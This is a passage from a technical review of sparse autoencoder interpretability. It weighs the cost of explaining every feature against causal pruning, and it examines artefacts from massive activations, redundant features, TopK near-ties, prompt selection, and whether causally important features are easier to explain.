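Some features also aren't worth explaining. In the 131,000-feature Gemma dictionary that Paulo and colleagues examined, 15 per cent of features were never active in 10 million tokens, and another 15 per cent were active no more than 200 times. If 15 per cent of the features in PIE's dictionary were also never active, leaving them out would lower the first break-even figure from 119 to about 101.

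These calculations leave out C, the causal estimates. On a single Nvidia A40 GPU, gradient-based pruning of 2,000 prompts took Chen and colleagues about 24 hours, while patching features one at a time took about 200. Assuming the GPU rents for $0.50 an hour, the two methods cost $12 and $100, so patching one at a time would roughly double the cost of a pruned task. Computing the gradients may account for little of the 24 hours, since keeping the most active features took about as long.

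Even after explaining every feature in the dictionary, researchers still need causal estimates to study which features affected a particular answer, though not if they only want to search the dictionary.

Researchers who run the explainer on their own hardware spend time instead of money. EleutherAI measured 3.1 seconds per explanation with Llama 3 70B on one GPU. At that speed, explaining the 4,400 features of a pruned task would take about four hours, and explaining the whole Llama dictionary would take 19 days.

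### Trained explainers

Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, do without example texts. They train a language model to read a feature's direction and write down what it means. The model gets a fixed prompt that ends with "The target concept is:", and at one layer they add the feature's direction to the activation vectors of the last few tokens:

h′ = h + α n̄ v̂

Here h is the original vector, v̂ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1, and n̄ is the average length of the vectors at those tokens. α, normally 0.2, sets the strength of the addition. Training changes only the layers after this point and uses up to 48,000 features whose explanations on Neuronpedia passed a quality filter. The model then completes the prompt in at most 15 tokens. *SAEExplainer* takes a similar approach.

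Training the largest version, with 27 billion parameters, took about two hours on four A100 GPUs. After that, interpreting a new feature takes only a short prompt and a few words of output, and nobody has to search a corpus for texts that activate it. This removes A from the sum and makes e very small, so reducing N saves much less than before.

The low-cost explanations are not always reliable. A language model judged that they agreed with Neuronpedia's explanations for 52 per cent of the features in one set of 1,000 unseen features and 56 per cent in another. The judge was lenient, accepting explanations that were broader or narrower than the reference, or strongly associated with it. The test also left out features with no coherent pattern. However, some disagreements may be improvements. For a feature that was consistently most active on the word "forever", the trained model named that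 word, while Neuronpedia's explanation was "lasting, enduring, eternal states".

With 12,000 training features, agreement was also much lower in late layers, at 25 per cent for layer 53 compared with 48 per cent for layer 16. Meng and colleagues trained a separate explainer for each layer they tested. Doing this for all 62 layers of the 27-billion-parameter Gemma would take about 500 GPU-hours, which is still modest for 262,000 features per layer. The layer 16 explainer also worked on a different dictionary for that layer without retraining, agreeing with 64 to 66 per cent of the reference explanations on the two larger test sets.

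PIE couldn't use such an explainer directly. A cross-layer transcoder feature writes a different vector to each later layer, so it has no single direction to add.

### Public explanations and the cost of errors

For the dictionaries on Neuronpedia, someone has often already paid to generate the explanations. A researcher can then prune first and look up the remaining features, or search the whole collection, for free. In that case, the quality of the explanations matters, and the break-even calculation no longer does.

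Meng and colleagues checked 200 random features from a Gemma Scope 2 dictionary by hand. For 155 of them, the strongest examples showed no coherent pattern. The other 45 had a coherent pattern, but the explanation was accurate for only 23 of them, or 11.5 per cent of the sample. The experts using DECODE judged 45 to 51 per cent to be well explained, but the two results don't contradict each other, because the dictionaries differ greatly in size and come from different models. If only 11.5 per cent of explanations are usable, PIE's price of $0.0235 becomes about $0.20 per usable explanation.

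Having a person read an explanation costs far more than generating it. The user study in *Semantic Regexes* used a survey of about ten minutes, in which participants saw six explanations and wrote three phrases that matched each one and a fourth that nearly matched. That is about 100 seconds per explanation, which is probably longer than a quick read takes but shorter than a careful check against the evidence. At an assumed wage of $50 an hour, that time costs $1.39 per feature, or 59 times PIE's language model cost.

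At this speed, 100 features take nearly three hours, and the 4,400 features from a pruned task take about 120 hours, or about $6,100 of a researcher's time. A whole dictionary would take seven working years, but people search a dictionary and read what they find rather than reading it from start to finish. The better economic argument for a small K is therefore that it saves researchers' time. They can save that time by ranking features before reading them, even if a language model has already explained them all.

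Scoring is also worth more once readers' time is counted. PIE's scoring costs $0.0137 per feature, so it pays for itself if it spares a reader one useless explanation in every hundred. Scores catch only some useless explanations, but even the threshold rule that Kim and colleagues tested would have spared readers 42 per cent of the incoherent features. For a small set of features that people will study closely, an agent such as DAFI, which revises each explanation over several rounds, can also be worth paying for.

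## How a causal filter picks the wrong features

A causal filter can measure every effect correctly and still select the wrong features. Some features have large effects only because of how one SAE happened to split up the activations. Others matter to the answer but show no effect when researchers test them one at a time, or on the particular prompts they chose.

### One oversized direction

In many language models, a few entries of the activation vector take enormous values at a few token positions, often including the first. Early feed-forward layers produce these massive activations, and the tokens that carry them attract a large share of the attention in later layers, almost regardless of the text. The values are large enough to dominate statistics computed over the activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, by Nathan Delisle and Chenhao Tan, reports that the first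 principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, accounted for about 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance in the middle layers of the models studied. SAE training minimises squared error, so an SAE has to reconstruct this component well.

An SAE can do this in many ways. Suppose the component is (100, 0, 0). An SAE could use one feature with direction (1, 0, 0) and strength 100, or two features with directions (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0.6, −0.8, 0), each with strength 83.3. The second entries of the two features cancel, so the sum is still (100, 0, 0). A differently trained SAE could use (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.6, 0, −0.8) instead. If training limits only the number of active features, as in Gao and colleagues' design, it doesn't favour any of these solutions, and the random starting weights can determine which one an SAE learns.

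Removing one feature from the first pair leaves (50, −66.7, 0). The large second entry, which was zero in the original vector, can badly disrupt the model's predictions, so the feature looks very important. But much of this disruption comes from breaking a cancellation that exists only in this SAE.

To see whether this happens in practice, Delisle and Tan trained several SAEs on each model with different random seeds. They ranked the features by how much the model's loss on Wikipedia text rose when they set each one to zero. They counted a feature as recurring if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with the direction of a feature in another SAE. The two pairs in the example above have a similarity of 0.36, so none of those features would count as recurring.

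In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features didn't recur, and the typical figure was about 47. Among 50 features chosen at random, only 19 to 27 would have failed to recur. Picking features by effect in these models would therefore give less reproducible features than picking them at random.

The cause was a small group of features that point partly along the dominant direction. Each model had 38 to 106 of them, about 1 per cent of the features that were ever active. Fewer than 3 per cent of the group recurred. In GPT-2, these features made up 94 per cent of the top 50. Delisle and Tan also removed only the part of each top feature that lay outside the dominant direction. In four of the five models, this did 88 to 100 per cent as much damage as removing the whole feature, which is consistent with the damage coming from broken cancellation.

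The problem is worst at the top of the ranking. In GPT-2, 60 per cent of the top 300 features recurred, but only 46 per cent of the top 150 did, about the same as in the whole dictionary. The problem therefore affects small budgets most, and a small budget is the main attraction of pruning.

The two Gemma 2 models looked unaffected when researchers ranked features by removing them, with 87 and 92 per cent of the top 50 recurring. Their dominant direction accounts for less of the variance, at 78 and 70 per cent. But when Delisle and Tan ranked features by gradient times activation, the kind of estimate that most pruning uses, only 46 and 16 per cent of the top 50 recurred, compared with 58 per cent of each whole dictionary. The problem may therefore still be present when someone prunes Gemma features by gradient.

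### Remedies for the oversized direction

The table gives the percentage of features that recur in another SAE. All columns after the first describe the top 50.

| Model | Whole dictionary | Ranked by setting to zero | Ranked by gradient | Aligned features excluded | SAE trained without the component | Another non-zero value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 47 | 6 | 13 | 78 | 73 | 83 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 63 | 6 | 6 | 90 | 92 | 28 |
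| Qwen-2.5-7B | 48 | 6 | 0 | 95 | 100 | 52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66 | 40 | 17 | 91 | 95 | 97 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 58 | 87 | 46 | 96 | 94 | 90 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58 | 92 | 16 | 92 | 95 | 93 |

The easiest remedy leaves the SAE unchanged. Delisle and Tan computed the squared cosine between each feature's direction and the dominant direction, then dropped every feature with a value of 0.01 or more before ranking the rest. This removed only 0.7 to 3.9 per cent of the features, and 77.5 to 96 per cent of the new top 50 recurred.

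The cut-off is strict, since a squared cosine of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees. It can exclude features that are only slightly aligned with the dominant direction and have a real effect of their own. This may have happened in Gemma 2 2B, where most of the original top 50 already recurred. Excluding the aligned features there reduced the average effect of the top 50 from 0.016 to 0.009.

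Another remedy is to subtract the dominant component before training the SAE and add it back to the SAE's output. In the models where important features had recurred less often than average, this raised the share of the top 50 features that recurred from 4–39.5 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent. The SAEs also reconstructed the rest of the activations more accurately. Researchers who rely on a public SAE would have to train a new one to do this.

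Penalising the total activation, as Cunningham and colleagues did, also works. In the example, the cancelling pair needs a total activation of 167 and the single aligned feature only 100, so the penalty favours the single feature. In SAEs of this type, 95 to 100 per cent of the top 50 features recurred in all eight models tested. On GPT-2, adding the penalty to the newer design raised the figure from 6 to 95 per cent. However, 73 per cent of that top 50 still leaned towards the dominant direction, so these reproducible features could be irrelevant to the task a researcher wants to explain.

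Changing the replacement value helps less reliably. Replacing a feature with its average did no better than setting it to zero. When Delisle and Tan changed a feature only where it was active, and used another positive value it takes elsewhere, they nearly solved the problem in Llama but not in Pythia-1.4B (last column of the table).

Ignoring the first token when measuring the loss raised the GPT-2 figure from 5.5 to 70 per cent. This probably won't work in every model, because removing the first token cuts the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97 to 4 per cent in GPT-2 but leaves it at 92 per cent in Pythia-1.4B and 99.7 per cent in Qwen.

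Delisle and Tan also tested whether the better rankings contained more useful features by trying to flip a model's choice between "is" and "are". They chose five features from the top 50 and copied their values from a prompt with a different subject. An edit counted as a success if it flipped the verb and the verb did not flip when they copied values from a prompt where only some other noun had changed. With the original top 50, no edit succeeded in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen. Excluding aligned features raised the success rates to 9, 32 and 4 per cent. In Gemma 2 2B, the rate was about 65 per cent with or without the exclusion. Excluding the artefacts makes room for relevant features, but a ranking based on general text may still contain few of them.

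It isn't clear how badly this affects public dictionaries. The recurrence tests used SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves, with 2,048 to 32,768 features each. For public SAEs, they measured only reconstruction error. The dominant direction distorted the reported error very little in the original Gemma Scope and in LlamaScope, but about twofold in Gemma Scope 2. They also tested crosscoders, which reconstruct two sets of activations at once, and only 3 to 4 per cent of the top 50 features recurred. Cross-layer transcoders imitate the feed-forward blocks that produce massive activations, so they might well have a similar problem, but Delisle and Tan didn't test them.

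To check a pruned set, a researcher can compute the dominant direction from a sample of activations and measure how closely each kept feature aligns with it. If an SAE trained with another seed is available, they can also look for a match for each feature there. If many of the top-ranked features are closely aligned or unmatched, the researcher has a reason to distrust the ranking before generating any explanations.

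### Whether paired prompts avoid the problem

Pruning methods that compare an original prompt with a corrupted one should avoid most of this. Chen and colleagues multiply each feature's gradient term by the change in its activation between the two prompts. A left-to-right language model computes the first token's activations without using later tokens. If both prompts start with the same token, each feature has the same activation at that token in both, so its score there is zero no matter how much damage removing it would do.

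At later positions, the cancellation should be close but not exact, because massive activations depend only weakly on the surrounding text. It could fail if the corrupted prompt changes or moves a token that carries a massive activation.

This is an inference from the formula, since Delisle and Tan didn't rank features with paired prompts. Their verb test supports it only weakly. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, copying the original top features' values from the paired prompt never flipped the verb, as one would expect if those values were nearly the same on both prompts. But the verb also wouldn't have flipped if those features had nothing to do with verbs.

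Filters that set features to zero or to an average lack this protection. However, the subtraction that provides it can also hide a feature that the answer needs, such as the one that marks two names as a pair. The alignment check above takes little enough compute to run on paired prompts too.

### Features that back each other up or work together

Pruning can also drop features that matter. Suppose features A and B are both active, and the output measure is 1 if the model gives the right answer and 0 if it doesn't. Either feature alone might be enough for the right answer, or both might be necessary.

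| Features left active | Measure if either is enough | Measure if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 0 |
| B only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If either feature A or feature B is enough on its own, removing just one changes nothing because the other is still there. A filter that removes one feature at a time therefore gives both a score of zero and may drop both, leaving neither to be interpreted. If the model needs both features, removing either one lowers the measure by 1, so the same filter finds them.

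The results reverse if the filter starts without either feature and restores one at a time. Restoring A alone has the full effect if either feature is enough, and no effect if the model needs both. So single-feature tests measure zero effect for redundant features when researchers remove them, and for jointly needed features when researchers restore them.

Gradient estimates have the same weakness, depending on where researchers compute the slope. If the activations of features A and B range from 0 to 1, the measure could be min(1, A + B) when either feature is enough and A × B when the model needs both. When both activations are 1, the slope for A is 0 for the redundant pair and 1 for the pair that works together. When both are 0, the slopes are reversed.

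Integrated gradients does better if A and B are at the same layer. It moves both activations from 0 to 1 together and averages the slopes along the way, which gives each feature a score of about 0.5 in either case. If A and B are at different layers, it runs a separate set of passes for each layer, so B stays at 1 while A moves, unless B depends on A. The scores then fail to show the redundancy again.

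Redundancy may be common in cross-layer transcoders. Chen and colleagues use it to explain why only about 255 of the 4,188 active feature occurrences per prompt in Llama (6 per cent), and 185 of 5,190 in Gemma (4 per cent), had any effect on their own.

The count alone doesn't establish this. Every occurrence before the first changed word has the same value on the original and corrupted prompts, so patching it has exactly zero effect, whether or not it has a backup. This could account for many of the zeros.

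It probably doesn't account for all of them. FAP also gives a score of zero to an occurrence with the same value on both prompts, yet its circuits kept improving as occurrences were added, up to 800. On an average Llama prompt, at least 545 of those 800 had no measurable effect on their own. Some of these probably differ between the two prompts and matter only as part of a group.

Testing pairs instead of single features catches only some redundant features. Llama's 4,188 occurrences form nearly 8.8 million possible pairs, and if any one of three features is enough, removing two of them still changes nothing. PIE's synergy reranking doesn't recover redundant features either, because it rewards only features that work together.

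Testing the whole selection at once is more practical and takes two runs per prompt. The researcher first keeps only the selected features, and if the model no longer gives the right answer, pruning has dropped something that matters. The researcher then removes only the selected features, and if the model still gives the right answer, the discarded features include a backup.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) discuss the same distinction in *Position*, a paper on what evidence interpretability claims require. A patching experiment can show that a set of features is sufficient to change the output, but other sets may be sufficient too, so calling the selected set "the mechanism" claims more than the experiment shows. Joshi et al. recommend testing both sufficiency and necessity, following work by Heimersheim and Nanda.

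### Near-ties

A very small difference in value can determine whether a feature is active at all. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest values at each token, so a feature that just misses the cut-off has an activation of exactly zero.

Suppose k is 2 and three features have values of 1.00, 0.50 and 0.49 before all but the two largest are set to zero. A researcher removes a feature at the previous layer, which lowers the second value to 0.48 and leaves the others unchanged. The third feature takes the second one's place in the top two, so its activation rises from 0 to 0.49 and the second feature's activation falls from 0.50 to 0. An attribution graph keeps the list of active features fixed, so it predicts a drop of 0.02 in the second feature and omits the third.

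Li (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin*, measured how often this happens in five pairs of public TopK SAEs at neighbouring layers of small Pythia models. Removing one feature changed which features were active at the next layer in 74 to 89 per cent of cases. In those cases, the features that switched on or off accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in activations.

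Li's proposed correction, the margin graph, predicts the new value of every feature, including inactive ones, and then applies the cut-off again. This lowered the median error for one pair of SAEs from 0.74 to 0.12, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as predicting no change.

But the corrected graph was worse at predicting the model's output. On a verb-agreement task, Li inserted each graph's predicted activations into the model and compared the resulting change in verb preference with the real one. The average error was 0.146 for the standard graph and 0.285 for the margin graph, which is worse than the 0.237 from predicting no change.

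This happens because when one feature replaces another, the SAE's reconstruction moves further than the model's own activation. The reconstruction error shifts the other way and cancels the excess, but Li's test held that error fixed. The newly active features accounted for only about 8 per cent of the real change in verb preference.

Near-ties therefore matter less to a researcher who ranks features by their effect on the output than to one who reads the links between features. A missing link doesn't show that one feature has no influence on another. How far this applies to other dictionaries is uncertain, because the models had at most 160 million parameters and the tests didn't cover cross-layer transcoders. In a pair of SAEs that keep every positive value, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5 per cent of the change.

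Near-ties also make graphs from different SAEs look more different than they are. Li trained SAEs with different seeds and tried to express one SAE's graph using another SAE's features. All of the second SAE's features together recovered 85 per cent of the graph, but its active features alone recovered 47 per cent. Adding back the tenth of the inactive features closest to the cut-off closed 73 per cent of that gap. A feature that is missing from another SAE's graph may therefore be just below that SAE's cut-off, which is worth checking before dismissing the feature.

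The direct check is to rerun the model with the feature removed and list which features are then active. This is exact, and in Li's tests it was also faster than the margin graph. For 48 removals at one token position on an A100 GPU, rerunning the relevant block took 2.9 milliseconds, compared with 10.3 for the margin graph.

The pruning budget also creates near-ties. Synergy reranking made almost no difference at K = 100, so features just inside the cut-off seem nearly interchangeable with those just outside it. A researcher can find these features by repeating the pruning with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller budget. They shouldn't base an account of the circuit on features that are kept at one budget but dropped at another.

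### The choice of prompts

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate how far a researcher can generalise from a measured effect. If changing part of a model's activations changes how often the model refuses harmful requests, the experiment supports a claim about the prompts tested. It doesn't show that the same part controls refusal under a new kind of jailbreak, a prompt designed to get round the model's safety training.

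They sort evidence into three levels that the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced. Association means that two things occur together, intervention means that changing one changes the other, and counterfactual claims concern what would have happened in a particular case. The explanation scores used in auto-interpretation are evidence of association, while ablation and patching are interventions.

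Joshi and colleagues annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers. The wording of roughly half allowed a stronger reading than the evidence supported. This is a pilot study, and the result depends on how the annotators interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which many researchers use loosely, so it is better evidence of unclear language than of false findings.

Their rule about counterfactuals seems too strict for some questions about single features. They argue that patching evidence isn't enough to show that a feature was necessary for a specific answer. But a researcher can rerun a language model on the same prompt with one feature removed and see whether the answer changes. The researcher must also specify what else stays fixed, such as the attention patterns or the SAE's reconstruction error. The rerun can't show whether the feature matters on other prompts.

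Missing an important feature is easy when it matters only occasionally. If it affects a share p of the relevant prompts, the chance that a random sample of n prompts includes none of them is

P(miss) = (1 − p)ⁿ

If a feature matters on 1 per cent of prompts, the chance that a random sample includes none of those prompts is 61 per cent with 50 prompts and 13 per cent with 200. Templates can make the problem worse. The 2,000 name prompts that Chen and colleagues used vary the names and objects within a fixed set of sentence structures. If a feature matters only in a structure that the templates leave out, adding more names won't reveal it. General text isn't a safe substitute either, since Sarkar and Deka missed nearly all of the verb-agreement features they were looking for when they used it.

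Averaging can hide a feature even when the sample includes prompts it affects. Suppose a feature changes the measure by 3 on 2 prompts out of 200 and has no effect on the rest. Its average effect is 0.03, so it ranks below a feature that changes the measure by 0.05 every time. A separate budget for each prompt, as in PIE, avoids this because the feature can still rank highly on the two prompts it affects.

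A researcher can check for this by selecting features on one set of prompts and testing them on another that differs in more than the names it uses. In their verb experiment, Delisle and Tan used separate sentence templates and words for choosing features and for the final test. A researcher can also prune on each set independently and compare the results. A feature that survives pruning on only one set may still be important there, but its explanation should state which prompts it applies to. For an audit, the second set should include the unusual prompts that most worry the auditor, because the comparison can't reveal a feature that matters only on prompts missing from both sets.

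## Whether causally important features are easier to explain

Chen and colleagues hypothesise that task-relevant features are "inherently more interpretable than the general population". If so, pruning would save money and also select features that are easier to explain, while explaining every feature would spend most of the money on irrelevant and obscure ones. Otherwise, pruning may leave a researcher with a few important features that nobody can describe.

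Causally important features could plausibly be easier or harder to explain than other features. A feature that the model relies on probably tracks something in the text, while a feature with no effect might be an accident of SAE training. But a feature that is active on the word "Tuesday" is easy to explain even if it has no effect, and a feature that carries an intermediate result between layers may have no short description.

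### Explanation scores in PIE

Chen and colleagues scored the kept features on clarity (whether texts written from the explanation activate the feature) and on purity and responsiveness (how well the explanation fits existing texts). These are the averages for the documentation task.

| Model and measure | FAP, K = 50 | FAP, K = 100 | FAP-Synergy, K = 50 | FAP-Synergy, K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
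| Llama, clarity | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Llama, purity | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Llama, responsiveness | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Gemma, clarity | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| Gemma, purity | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Gemma, responsiveness | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Every score falls when the budget doubles. FAP's top 100 occurrences on a prompt include its top 50, so the added features must be harder to explain. If the larger budget doubled the number of distinct features, the new ones would average about 0.53 for clarity and 0.25 for purity on Llama. This is the paper's best support for the hypothesis, because it links higher causal rank to clearer features.

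The drop could also come from some other difference between the two scoring runs. Clarity fell by 0.10 to 0.16 for all four pruning methods that Chen and colleagues scored, even though the methods rank features quite differently, and a difference between the runs would also produce this pattern. Scores broken down by rank within one run would help to rule this out.

A bigger problem is that the explanation scores have no control group. Chen and colleagues compared the KL divergence of their circuits with that of randomly chosen active features and of the most active features, but they gave explanation scores for neither set. The results therefore don't show whether 0.63 is better than an ordinary active feature would score. Explaining and scoring 100 random active features would have cost $2.35 at PIE's prices.

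The closest outside figures don't support the hypothesis. Puri and colleagues reported average scores of 0.57 for clarity, 0.69 for purity and 0.78 for responsiveness on a Gemma Scope dictionary without pruning. PIE's Gemma features at K = 100 score slightly higher on clarity and clearly lower on purity and responsiveness. But the dictionaries, explainers and test texts all differ, so this comparison can't replace a control.

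A control also matters because a respectable score is easy to get. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested SAEs with some core components frozen at random values throughout training. Their features got nearly the same explanation scores as features from fully trained SAEs. Even when the random component was the encoder, which determines when each feature is active, about 30 per cent of features scored above 0.7.

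Chen and colleagues also conclude that FAP-Synergy finds clearer features than the other methods at K = 50. But its lead over plain FAP is at most 0.05 on either task, about the same as the ± value they report for each score. They call these values standard deviations, but the values are probably standard errors, since scores for single features normally vary far more. If so, the lead could easily be due to chance.

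### Important features compared with random ones

In each of eight models, Delisle and Tan compared the 100 features whose removal most increased the loss on Wikipedia text with a control group of 100 random features that were active at least sometimes. One language model explained each feature from up to 30 examples, and another judged the explanation with a detection test on new texts, half of which activated the feature. The two language models, Qwen2.5-32B and Mistral Small, then swapped roles.

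The score, AUROC, is the chance that the judge rates a random active text above a random inactive one, so guessing gives 0.5. Each cell below gives the score with Qwen as the explainer, then with Mistral. "Corrected" means that Delisle and Tan retrained the SAE on activations with their dominant direction removed.

| Model | Important | Random | Important, corrected | Random, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
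| GPT-2 | 0.47 / 0.67 | 0.75 / 0.71 | 0.73 / 0.72 | 0.76 / 0.72 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.74 / 0.71 | 0.74 / 0.70 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 / 0.67 | 0.77 / 0.73 | 0.73 / 0.74 | 0.76 / 0.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 / 0.65 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.77 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 / 0.59 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 0.72 / 0.70 | 0.82 / 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.78 | 0.74 / 0.73 | 0.81 / 0.77 |
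| Gemma 2 2B | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.83 / 0.79 | 0.76 / 0.75 | 0.81 / 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.76 / 0.73 | 0.83 / 0.78 | 0.77 / 0.76 | 0.80 / 0.75 |

Before the correction, the important features in the first five models were much harder to explain than random ones. Qwen's explanations of those in GPT-2 were no better than guessing. This fits the finding that most top-ranked features in these models are artefacts of how one SAE reconstructed the dominant direction, since such features needn't correspond to anything in the text.

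The correction removed most of the gap, but important features still scored lower than random ones in 13 of the 16 comparisons, by an average of 0.04 with Qwen explaining and 0.02 with Mistral. Gaps this small could be noise in any one model. But Delisle and Tan also ran a harder test, in which the texts that didn't activate the feature did activate a similar one. The corrected important features scored lower in all 16 comparisons on that test, by about 0.06 on average.

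In Llama too, the important features score lower than random ones once the correction removes the dominant direction. Before the correction, they scored slightly higher. The features that rebuild the dominant direction are active almost exclusively on the special token that marks the start of a text, which makes them very easy to describe and recognise and probably explains the higher scores.

### Importance for one task or for text in general

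Marks and colleagues found the opposite when they had people judge the features. They recruited machine learning researchers through a Slack channel to describe each feature and rate its interpretability from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8. The 30 features with the largest effect on verb agreement averaged 62.3, and the 30 with the largest effect on the biography classifier averaged 81.5.

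Both studies may be right, because they rank features by different effects. Delisle and Tan average the damage over ordinary text, which favours features that are often active. Features that matter only on rare texts rank lower, though they may well be easier to describe. Marks and colleagues rank features by their effect on a narrow task. The biography classifier relied on gender and profession, which people can readily name, and the advantage was much smaller for the grammatical task.

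PIE is closer to the second case, so the human ratings make its hypothesis more credible than Delisle and Tan's results alone would, but they don't confirm it. Marks and colleagues drew their random features uniformly, without matching them to the features active on the task's prompts. Sixty selected features from two tasks are also a small sample for a claim about features in general.

### Features that change what the model writes

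Scores that test only what activates a feature may undervalue features whose role is clearer from their effect. In their study of steering, Arad and colleagues give each feature separate input and output scores. Both start from the 20 words that the feature's direction most promotes, according to the weights. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those words.

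For the output score, they turn the feature up strongly while the model reads "In my experience,". They find the word among the 20 that now ranks highest as a continuation and compute

P = (1 − r / V) × p

Here p is the word's probability, r is its rank and V is the vocabulary size. The output score is P after the change minus P before it. For a word near the top of the ranking, the score is roughly the rise in its probability.

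A feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 2B is active on "primary" and points towards the same word. It has an input score of 0.82 and an output score close to zero. Turning it up a little does nothing, and turning it up a lot makes the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in a later layer that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Turning it up makes the model write about a girl whose hair is a mess.

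Among 100 random features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, few had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in the first half of the layers and output scores in the last third, while the layers between them scored low on both. Features with two high scores often made the model write associated words instead of the concept itself. For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about "lenses".

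This doesn't show that features with a strong effect are hard to explain. The input score measures whether a feature promotes the same words that activate it. In DAFI's tests, the feature that activates on "tourism" and promotes "Malibu" would have a low input score, although a person could easily describe both what activates it and what it promotes. But PIE bases its explanations on activating texts, so if its scores fall short, part of the reason could be that it explains what activates features rather than what they promote.

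Selecting features by output score does improve steering. The AxBench benchmark uses a language model to judge steered text for the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. Dropping features with an output score below 0.1 raised the average AxBench score from 0.29 to 0.55 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at another. Arad and colleagues describe the improvement as two- to threefold, but they are comparing against the benchmark's published SAE scores of 0.19 and 0.14. Relative to their own unfiltered run, the scores rose by factors of 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter. Prompting the model for the concept, without steering, scored about 1.07 at both layers.

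Better explanations can also help with this choice. *From Input to Output* reports that DAFI, which explains both sides of a feature, selected better steering features on AxBench than output-score filtering did.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

Another way to look for a link is to compare whole dictionaries. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 SAEs of five designs on three language models, with about 50 to 820 features active per token. They gave each SAE an average explanation score and an average steering score, both based on 100 of its features. Then they checked how often the two scores put a pair of SAEs in the same order:

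τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

They found τ = 0.298, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.16 to 0.42, which means that the more interpretable SAE was also better for steering in about 65 per cent of the pairs. The link was strongest in the sparsest SAEs, with τ falling from 0.54 at 50 active features per token to 0.35 at 80 and 0.18 at 160. It was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Many public dictionaries have 150 active features or fewer, so the pooled figure may understate the link for them, although the estimate at each sparsity level comes from only 15 SAEs.

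A link between dictionaries needn't hold between the features inside one. Training with fewer active features might improve a dictionary's average interpretability and average steering performance, even if its best features for steering are still its least interpretable ones. Someone who is pruning has already chosen a dictionary and needs to know how interpretability and steering are related among its features, which τ doesn't measure.

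Wang and colleagues next selected features by how much turning each one up changed the probability of the model's most likely next word. This raised the average steering score from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.17 to 0.40 on Qwen 2.5 3B and from 0.14 to 0.29 on Gemma 2 9B. Selecting by output score gave 0.23, 0.29 and 0.26 on the same models. Part of the advantage may come from testing several subsets for each SAE and keeping the best.

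Wang and colleagues report that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes after this selection. Their figure, τ = −0.07, relates an SAE's original explanation score to its percentage gain in steering, not to its steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises a less interpretable SAE's steering score from 0.10 to 0.30 and a more interpretable one's from 0.20 to 0.40. The more interpretable SAE steers better both before and after selection, but its gain is 100 per cent and the other's is 200. The correlation with the gain could therefore be near zero even if the correlation with the final score is positive. Wang and colleagues also didn't compare the explanation scores of the selected and rejected features.

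### How much disagreement remains

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what these studies measured. Arad et al. and Wang et al. turned features up to steer the model, so their results are weak evidence about whether the features that cause a particular answer are easy to explain. Delisle and Tan's largest gaps came from SAEs with a known flaw and mostly disappeared when they fixed the flaw.

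The gap between important and random features also depends on the explainer and judge. On the same uncorrected GPT-2 features, it was 0.28 with one pairing and 0.05 with the other. This fits van der Ben and colleagues' finding that such choices can change scores more than the type of SAE does.

The remaining disagreement is between the human ratings for narrow tasks, which favour important features, and Delisle and Tan's corrected scores for general text, which slightly favour random ones. PIE's hypothesis concerns narrow tasks, where the evidence is more supportive but limited. For now, the case for pruning must rest on relevance and cost.

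A direct test would use one dictionary and several tasks. For each task, researchers would rank the active features by effect, after removing any that align with the dominant direction. They would then compare the top-ranked features with other active features from the same layers that fire about as often in general text. Without that matching, a difference in scores might only reflect how common the features are. The same model would explain every feature from both input and output evidence, and the judges wouldn't know which group a feature came from. The tests should include the harder inactive texts, with shuffled explanations as a baseline.

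The test would need more features than earlier studies used. Delisle and Tan's confidence intervals imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.18 for single-feature scores. With that spread, researchers would need about 560 features in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.03. Explaining and scoring both groups would cost about $27 per task at PIE's prices.

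## What explaining every feature finds, and where it fails

Researchers can apply a causal filter only after they have named a behaviour and written prompts that show it. A researcher checking a new model for a strange bias or a hidden goal may have neither. The main argument for explaining every feature is that the explanations might point to behaviours nobody thought to test.

### Unknown concepts and unknown behaviours

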